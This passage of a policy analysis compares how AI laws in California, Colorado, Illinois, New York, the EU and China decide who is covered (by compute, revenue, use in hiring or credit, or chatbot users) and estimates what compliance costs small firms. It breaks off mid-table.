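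The university's position in California looks unintended. Its revenue has nothing to do with AI, and a research group may have no access to the hospital's revenue. SB 53 has no academic exemption, although another part of it plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, within the University of California if possible. For now the problem is mostly theoretical, because few research groups can spend $200 million on one model. If compute became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost about $21 million, which a well-funded group might manage. New York's exemption for academic research avoids the burden, but a model stolen from a university is as dangerous as one stolen from a company.

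### Keep compute, or test for capability?

Even Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of the case for compute. They write that nobody has yet found a better technical proxy for dangerous capabilities, and they expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold lawmakers set today. A fixed threshold is therefore more likely to include too many ordinary models than to miss the leading ones. Lawmakers can correct this by raising the threshold or by adding a revenue condition, as the states have done. A compute threshold also lets other companies check at very little cost whether they are covered. A company that has spent $50,000 on training knows at once that it is thousands of times below the threshold.

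A capability-based trigger would instead apply to a model that can do something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Because it depends on the risk itself, it would cover an efficient or distilled model as well as a huge one. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually want such a threshold, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main reasons for caution. First, researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, especially during training. Second, if finding a dangerous ability makes a law apply, developers have a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers for most of its information about such abilities.

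Developers would also have to pay to test their models just to find out whether the law covered them. Suppose thorough testing costs $200,000. That is 0.14% of the training bill for a developer that spent $139 million on training, but 10% for one that spent $2 million, which might then learn that it is exempt. Checking coverage would become one of the most expensive parts of the law for the companies that a threshold is supposed to protect.

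SB 53 avoids this by using the two measures in sequence. Compute and revenue determine which companies must write a framework, and those companies must then explain in it how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. Finding a dangerous capability does not bring a company under the law, because the law already covers the company. This seems the better use of capability tests while they remain expensive and disputed, but it does not address a dangerous model from a developer below the compute line.

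### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois requires the most of large developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Unlike California and New York, it requires large frontier developers to pay for an annual compliance audit by an independent third party.

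The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer counts as large based on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer that first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and come under the audit duty around the beginning of April. That is little time to find an auditor in a new profession, though a company approaching the threshold can anticipate the duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law (MLex, 2026), which is decent evidence that the biggest developers can bear the cost, but little evidence that a company that has only just passed the threshold can.

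A narrow trigger can also concentrate the cost of supervision. New York requires large frontier developers to file details of their ownership and share the cost of running the disclosure programme, so each company pays more when fewer meet the threshold. The sums are probably modest for companies of this size, but a legislature could not fund supervision of hobbyists this way.

California's 2026 audit laws have quite different triggers. AB 1405 applies to auditors, with no size threshold for them or for the companies they audit. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must describe their methods, follow rules on independence, keep the evidence behind each audit for at least ten years, and pay an annual fee no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Licensed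 accountants can satisfy some of these requirements by following their own profession's standards.

An earlier version covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to perform. The final definition includes any audit of the controls or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. A freelance engineer who charges a small company to check whether its image generator marks its output properly may therefore have to register. The law does not define "audit", so the engineer could argue that an informal check isn't one. If that argument fails, cheap outside help with SB 1000 may become more expensive for small companies or disappear.

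AB 1405 does not require any developer to commission an audit. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the companion bill, that California had not yet enacted such a requirement. SB 813 creates only a voluntary system for developers, in which independent organisations assess AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating a separate regime. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require audits of frontier developers and override state laws on the subject, but MLex reported in September that it had not advanced.

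### Covering companies by name

The White House accord of September 2026 covers companies by name, so it doesn't require measuring compute, revenue or spending. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as having made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

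Because the accord lists six companies by name, no company has to count operations or decide which costs are research to find out whether it is covered. Nor can a company get off the list by training a slightly smaller model. But a list can go out of date. If a seventh company trains a more capable model next year, it will have no commitments under the accord unless it agrees to join. A binding law that named specific companies would also invite a constitutional challenge.

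## Duties triggered by use in hiring, credit and other decisions

A firm with 20 employees is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it may well buy software that ranks job applicants. This use can trigger duties in the EU, Colorado and California, however little compute went into the software. Legislators chose this trigger because the harm comes from the decision. Losing a job or a loan because of a bad score is just as harmful when the company using the software is small.

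### The same program in different settings

Under the EU's AI Act, a program that scores people on their financial records is high-risk if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. The Act expressly excludes fraud detection, so the program is not high-risk if the bank uses it only for that. A shop that uses it to decide who receives a catalogue has no high-risk duties either.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It excludes advertising, search, fraud prevention, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, as well as a general-purpose chatbot if nobody intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use prohibit such decisions. A manager who pastes 80 CVs into that chatbot and asks for a ranking has probably brought the employer under the law without buying anything. In the EU, a company that repurposes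 a general-purpose system for a high-risk use may even take on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of a deployer.

Checking whether a duty triggered by use applies is harder than checking whether a compute threshold is met, because a company may not know what its staff ask a chatbot to do.

### The EU's list and its new dates

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A program that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk.

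The provider does most of the compliance work and must document the system, test it and put risk controls in place before selling it. Deployers have fewer duties, although public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending law of July 2026 moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards that are supposed to tell companies how to comply were late. Without them, each small provider would have had to work out for itself what an adequate risk-management system looks like.

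The delay gives providers a reason to launch early and then change little, because a system on the market before December 2027 comes under these rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

The same law extended help previously reserved for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They get simpler documentation templates, more proportionate quality management, priority access to supervised test environments and lower caps on fines. A firm with 20 employees already qualified for this help. The smallest firms got more time to comply in 2026, but they were not exempted.

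### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado passed its first law on these decisions, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, notify people and hear appeals. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to notify people and hear appeals.

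That law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had criticised its complexity when he signed it, and on 14 May 2026 he signed SB 26-189, which replaces it from 1 January 2027. The Senate passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law had been "pretty aggressive".

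Colorado's new law drops the risk programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. A deployer must post a notice that it uses the technology, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The revised law has no exemption for small firms, but this changes less for a firm with 20 employees than it might seem. Legislators removed the duties from which small deployers had been exempt, and the duties they kept are roughly equivalent to those that small deployers would have had under the earlier law.

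Enforcement is milder than under California's marking law. Only the attorney general can sue, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. With so little money, the department will have to rely on complaints to find violations among Colorado's many employers.

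### What Colorado's rules may add

Colorado's statute covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) compares two readings of this phrase that the attorney general offered in August 2026. The broad reading would exclude only trivial influences, while the narrow one would also exclude a tool if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

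The October draft took the narrow reading, but it presumes material influence whenever the decision-maker has seen the tool's output and the decision agrees with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a careful manager who reads every application and reaches the same conclusion as the software.

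The objection is logically sound, though the draft lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing an independent review of substantial information. This takes records, so an employer that wants to stay outside the law must create some of the paperwork the law would require.

Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no figures on the cost of compliance. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Few small employers would have noticed in time to request one. EPIC, a privacy group, pressed for stronger rules at the same October hearing.

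The attorney general has to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law starts, which leaves employers little or no time to prepare. The department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that statement doesn't bind it. Litigation may delay enforcement further. In a case brought by xAI, a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

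### California's combination of context and size

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They combine a context trigger with the size thresholds of the state's privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a business only if its annual revenue exceeds about $28 million, it processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

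The context trigger is also narrower than Colorado's. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making. It does not meet this test if a person understands the output, reviews it with the other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

| Law | Duties of the developer or seller | Duties of the business using the tool | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
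| EU AI Act, Annex III | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logging, quality management and a conformity assessment | Follow instructions, assign trained overseers, monitor, keep logs and inform people | Simpler paperwork and lower fines |
| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | Reasonable care against discrimination, and documentation | Reasonable care, risk programme, impact assessments, notices, correction and appeal | No risk programme or impact assessments below 50 employees, on conditions |
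| Colorado, 2026 | Documentation, news of important updates, and records | Notices, explanations, correction, human review and records | None based on size |
| California | Give buyers facts they need for a risk assessment | Risk assessment, notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | Exempt if below all three privacy-law thresholds |

### The EU's cost estimates

The European Commission published estimates of compliance costs in 2021, with the first draft of the AI Act. A supporting study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated how much working time each requirement would take and multiplied that time by a wage. On that basis, the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. It expected a deployer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human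 oversight.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a smaller company with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that the total was wrong because it applied the highest possible cost, 17% of a system's development budget, to all spending on AI. Most AI systems are not high-risk, and the 17% figure was for a company that met none of the Act's requirements before it was passed. The €400,000 was essentially the cost of building a quality management system from scratch and running it for a year.

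CEPS had the stronger argument about the total cost. But a start-up selling its first hiring tool may have no quality management system, in which case the upper figure is a better guide to its costs than an average that includes established manufacturers. Neither figure applies to an employer that only buys the tool, because quality management is the provider's duty.

### California's hours and the language models' hours

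California's economists had to estimate the cost of the privacy agency's rules before the agency could adopt them. Rinehart (2025) describes their method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. After talking to people in industry, the economists assumed that a firm's first risk assessment would take 120 hours. They priced each hour at $56.40, the average wage of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer, for a total of $6,768.

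The economists estimated that the duties on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time in the first year, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. This estimate is weaker because it came from their "own understanding of the regulatory delta" rather than from industry. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

Rinehart suspected that these figures were too low, and asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

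| Duty | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 hours | 400–580 hours | 90–250 hours |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 hours | 150–240 hours | 40–150 hours |
| Automated-decision duties, first year | 240–360 hours | 450–730 hours | 80–300 hours |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The evidence for later years supports this, since all three models' estimates were higher than the official ones. The evidence for the first year is mixed, because ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is lower than the official range.

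The models also had no records of what firms had spent, so agreement among their estimates would prove little, and the estimates often differ. *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the same method to a different bill and produced ten-year costs per firm ranging from $620,000 to $8.3 million. The estimates also differed on whether developers or deployers would pay more. Rinehart calls the article's economy-wide totals rough and says they are sure to be too high.

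The first article's ten-year totals also don't match the official annual figures. Official figures put risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or at most $765 million over ten years. Rinehart's total for the same official scenario is $4 billion to $7 billion. The totals for automated decisions are also about nine times what the official figures imply at the upper end, and the article gives no assumption that would explain the gap.

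Official estimates can also be wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, which found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The wages used in estimates are also uncertain. A small firm without a compliance officer may have to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the 120-hour assessment would cost $17,760.

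### How narrower rules cut California's total

The official cost estimate depended heavily on how many businesses the rules would apply to. The economists did not know, so they averaged the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law. For automated decisions, the average was about $835 million in the first year.

The agency then dropped extensive profiling and AI training as triggers for the automated-decision duties, and limited those duties to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. In May 2025 its staff cut their estimate of first-year costs to $143 million and predicted that nine in ten of the businesses originally affected would no longer have to comply.

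At 300 hours, the middle of the official range, compliance costs $27,342 per business. For a tenth of the 52,326 businesses, that comes to $143 million. The total fell by 83% because fewer businesses were covered, but each business still covered faced the same $27,342. A legislature that wants to help small firms has to look at the cost per firm, because a narrower trigger can reduce the total without reducing the cost to each firm still covered.

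### A 20-person firm that buys a hiring tool

A hypothetical firm has 20 employees and annual revenue of $4 million. It buys a program that scores CVs, receives 240 applications a year for three jobs, and interviews only the applicants with the highest scores.

**In California** the firm has no duties under these rules unless it handles the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, or depends on selling such information for its income. A small online shop could reach the first threshold because of its customers, even though they have nothing to do with its hiring. It would then have to give applicants notice and access to information, and assess the risks. It might not have to offer an opt-out or appeal, because California waives that requirement for tools that only assess ability to do the job, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

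**In the EU**, a firm like this would be a deployer from 2 December 2027. It would have to follow the provider's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell applicants about the system and explain a decision to any rejected applicant who asked. If the system was on the market before that date and nobody has substantially modified it since, the high-risk rules would not apply. The firm may not be able to tell whether an update counts as a substantial modification, so it would have to ask the provider.

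**Colorado** requires the most of the firm, starting on 1 January 2027. The firm must post a notice and send an explanation to everyone the tool helped to reject, which could be 237 people a year. The August draft rules would require each explanation to give the specific reasons and, if the score drove the outcome, the actual score. If the seller cannot supply the reasons, the firm cannot lawfully use the tool.

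Human review is difficult for a firm this small. The August draft called for a reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. If the owner makes the hiring decisions, everyone else in the firm works under the owner. The draft also called for the employer to delay the rejection, where possible, until the review was complete, which Fisher Phillips estimates could keep a job open for about two months. The firm could argue that a review is not commercially reasonable. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a deployer's size, capacity and costs can support that argument under the draft, but the firm would have to prove its case with specific evidence.

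Fisher Phillips warns that an employer that sets its own scoring thresholds may also become a developer and take on further duties. That risk looks small for this firm because the statute excludes anyone who develops a system for internal use and does not make it available to others.

### When dropping the tool is the cheapest way to comply

The fixed time needed for compliance matters here, as some illustrative figures show. If reading a CV takes five minutes, the program saves the firm at most 20 hours a year. Suppose the firm spends 40 hours learning Colorado's rules, questioning the seller, writing the notices and training a reviewer, and software then sends the notices. If 1% of rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes two hours, that adds about five hours a year. In the first year, the firm spends 45 hours to save 20. If keeping up with the rules then takes six hours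 a year, the total time saved exceeds the total time spent only in the fourth year.

A company with 24,000 applicants would save 2,000 hours. Even if it spent 400 hours on preparation and 474 on reviews, it would still save 1,126 hours in the first year.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* warn that small businesses may abandon AI tools or leave the Colorado market because they can absorb the costs less easily than large enterprises. On these figures, it is plausible that the firm would abandon its tool, but the loss would be modest, since it would go back to spending 20 hours a year reading CVs. It has little reason to leave the state. A small lender that scores thousands of loan applications, or a start-up whose only product is a hiring tool, cannot go back to manual work so easily.

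## Chatbot notices and training-data summaries: duties without a size limit

Two California laws impose AI duties without exempting small developers. One requires anyone whose companion chatbot could pass for a human to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The other requires anyone who releases a generative AI system to publish a summary of its training data. The chatbot notice takes one line of text, while a small employer in Colorado may need 40 hours to prepare for using a hiring tool.

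### What came with the notice

SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. The statute, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A student who runs a virtual-friend app for 300 people therefore has the same duties as a company with 100 million users.

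Those duties require much more than the notice. The hours in this table are assumptions about a small operator, chosen only to show how much the duties differ.

| Duty in SB 243 as signed | What the operator has to do | Hours, first time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | 1 |
| Warning | Tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | 1 |
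| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details | 40 |
| Known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content | 20 |
| Annual report, from July 2027 | Send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals and a description of the protocols | 10 |

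On these figures, the notice takes one of the 72 hours. Like media labels, it requires a judgment about realism, but an operator can avoid this by always showing the notice. The protocol takes longest because the operator has to recognise suicidal thoughts in users' messages and test whether the chatbot responds properly. A supplier's model may already do some of this. For the annual report, software can count referrals, but the law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which a student is unlikely to have.

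Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, whereas only government lawyers can enforce the marking law. The family of a harmed user has a strong reason to sue even a tiny operator, and defending one such case could cost far more than the 72 hours of work.

### Did the cheap duty carry the others?

All the duties in SB 243 use the same definition of an operator, so they all apply regardless of the operator's size. The low cost of the notice is probably not why the law has no size limit. A user in crisis is in as much danger on an app with 300 users as on one with 100 million, which is a good argument for requiring a crisis protocol from every operator, even if complying takes 40 hours.

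That argument doesn't apply to the annual report. The Office of Suicide Prevention would learn very little about the state as a whole from a handful of referrals from a student's app, and it would have lost almost no information if the duty had started at a few thousand users.

Legislators did consider the cost of at least one duty. In July 2025 the bill still required regular third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, which listed TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents. The final law doesn't require audits of any operator, though legislators could have kept the requirement for the largest ones.

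Working out whether the law applies is also harder than giving the notice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that firms may not know whether a customer's repeated conversations with a chatbot amount to a "sustained" relationship. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, but a shop whose assistant also chats about a customer's day may need legal advice to know whether it is covered.

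### The 2026 amendments

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a much longer list, most of which take effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), uses different triggers for different duties.

| Duty in SB 1119 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Determine users' ages, or give everyone the protections for children | Every operator |
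| Publish a description of the age checks | Operators that exclude children |
| Assess and reduce risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | Operators that admit children |
| Run a crisis protocol, parental controls, time limits and a way for outsiders to report incidents | Operators that admit children |
| Commission an independent child safety audit every two years | Operators that admit children and have annual gross revenue of at least $500 million; from 2032, all operators that admit children |

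*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this as the only American law that requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. Legislators dropped the audit requirement in 2025 and restored it a year later with a revenue threshold. Public concern about children and chatbots may explain its return better than the threshold does, but the threshold removed the objection that a start-up could not afford an auditor.

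The other expensive duties have no size limit. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, an operator that admits children must test its safety controls with representative samples of children and parents. At $200 per family, recruiting and paying 40 families would cost $8,000, not counting analysis of the results. The operator must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including excessive flattery and claims to be conscious, which are hard to rule out in a chatbot that writes its own replies.

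Many small operators will find it cheapest to exclude everyone under 18. An operator can request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or the app store, so it may not have to build its own age check. An operator that doesn't want to determine ages can treat all users as children, but adults would then start with a limit of two hours a day. Excluding children makes sense for a virtual-romance app, but it would be a loss if the makers of a harmless storytelling companion did the same because they could not afford the paperwork.

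The new trigger also settles a dispute over whether protections should depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor. California now requires operators to determine users' ages or assume that everyone is a child. SB 243 protected only users whom the operator knew to be minors, which gave operators a reason not to find out. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports the same dispute over bills in other states. One critic calls such provisions a "technical loophole", while the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, fears that they could force companies to verify ages.

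SB 1119's penalties are easier to defend than those for unmarked images because they grow with the number of children affected. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The maximum for a negligent violation affecting ten children is therefore $50,000, however long it lasts, unless a court treats each day as a new violation. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of the main protections, although emotional harm must amount to serious distress. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), no other bill it reviewed from the session created such a right.

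### Twelve states and no exemption for small operators

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require a notice and a crisis protocol, and that all but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors. The paper lists exemptions for business chatbots and limited game features in every state except Hawaii, but none for small operators.

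The organisation that makes a chatbot available to users is responsible for it, even if it runs on another company's model, according to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest laws, which cover public services that mainly simulate human conversation, including those not designed as companions.

The duties that accompany the notice vary a good deal:

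- New York requires a notice at the start of a session and every three hours for users of all ages. It requires no annual report, but the penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.
- Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.
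- Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. A small operator would struggle to show that a general language model is incapable of them.
- Oregon and Washington let individuals sue for fixed damages, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes.

The student's app is probably available in all twelve states. If each law takes five hours to learn, the student has to read for 60 hours to find out how to word and time a notice that takes one hour to add. Each legislature could reasonably have considered its own notice requirement easy to meet, because none had to account for the other eleven states' laws.

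### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter article, sets out the twelve topics, which are

- the sources or owners of the datasets,
- how the data serves the system's purpose,
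- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed,
- the kinds of data,
- whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights or is entirely in the public domain,
- whether the developer bought or licensed it,
- whether it includes personal information,
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information,
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it,
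- when the developer collected it and whether collection continues,
- when the developer first used it, and
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

A developer can be a person or an organisation, and the term includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. The duty applies to free systems and to releases going back to 1 January 2022. Certain security, aviation and national defence systems are exempt, but there is no exemption for small developers or open-weight models.

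The hobbyist with the botanical drawings therefore probably has to publish a summary. Describing a few hundred drawings might take two hours, which at $50 an hour comes to $100. That is half of what the hobbyist spent on training, but still modest. A hobbyist who shares models only through Hugging Face may also have to create a website, because the law requires developers to post the summary on their own site.

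It is less clear whether the hobbyist must also describe the data behind the original model. The court's summary of the law, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), refers to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that describing the hobbyist's own drawings is enough. But it also refers to datasets "used in the development of" the system, which could include everything the original developer used. If the original developer published a good summary, the hobbyist can link to it. If not, the hobbyist cannot find out what data was used, so the broader reading would make it impossible to comply with a duty that costs $100 under the narrower reading.

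### How companies have complied

So far, large companies have kept their summaries general. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator could not tell from either summary whether the company had trained on a particular drawing.

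Summaries like these take little effort to write, and small developers could copy the format. But no court has decided whether they are detailed enough. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, and a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. A developer risks an enforcement action by giving too little detail, but may help its competitors by giving too much.

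Requiring more detail could raise the cost enormously. AB 412, a bill that California legislators were considering in June 2026, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that nobody could comply in practice, because the information often does not exist. The article opposes the bill, but its objection is plausible because a collection of billions of web pages rarely comes with a record of who owns each text and picture. Both measures could be called training-data transparency, so an estimate of the cost of "transparency" is of little use unless it specifies what developers must disclose.

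### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that forcing the company to reveal it takes property in breach of the Constitution. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

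California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The summaries published so far support the state on this point. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

Whether a law that compels speech is upheld depends largely on which test the courts apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. An intermediate test for commercial speech requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test lets the state require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

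On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he said it was too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

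The case will resolve little for small developers. xAI asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI, so a temporary order in its favour would not directly free the hobbyist from the law. Trade secrets are mainly a concern for companies with valuable data, which partly reverses the usual pattern of small firms bearing the heaviest burden. However, a start-up whose only asset is an unusual dataset could lose more than xAI.

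The litigation may matter more for SB 1119. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to an earlier California law that required online services to report on risks to children and how they reduced those risks. SB 1119's requirements for risk assessments and published safety policies may face a similar challenge. A notice that a chatbot is a machine gives only a plain fact about a product, so it is probably the easiest of these duties to defend in court and the cheapest to meet.

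### A visitor count in California and a user count in China

California already had a law on bots when it passed SB 243. SB 1001, from 2018, prohibits anyone from using a bot to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability. The rule applies on any public site, whatever its size. The law also defines an online platform as a public website or app with at least 10 million unique monthly American visitors or users in most of the previous 12 months, but that definition matters only for a clause confirming that service providers of online platforms have no duty under the law.

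The trigger in SB 1001 is therefore deception for a particular purpose. Someone using a harmless bot on a hobby forum doesn't have to give notice, but someone using a bot to sell fake medicine does, even on a site with 50 visitors. The drawback is that a prosecutor has to prove what the bot's user intended. Under SB 243, the duty depends only on whether a reasonable person would be misled.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes many duties for all providers, including telling users that they are talking to AI, reminding them of the time after every two hours of continuous use if they show signs of dependence, and contacting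 a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is in danger. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

Providers of any size must also conduct a safety assessment before launch, and another if new technology significantly changes the service. When a provider reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, it must conduct a further assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. Both figures also appear in the law firm Han Kun's (2026) summary of the final rules.

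Repeating the assessment at that point makes sense because the report must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, which a provider can only guess before launch. The first assessment is still a large fixed cost for a start-up with no users. The rules make some allowance for size by requiring content-management staff and technical measures in proportion to the service's type, scale and users. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

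### Setting a trigger for each duty

When a law uses one trigger for several duties, at least one of those duties will usually apply too broadly or too narrowly. Suppose a state has 1,000 chatbot operators, ten of them large. A notice costs each operator $100, and an audit costs each $50,000.

| Design | Total cost | Operators that give notice | Operators audited |
|---|---|---|---|
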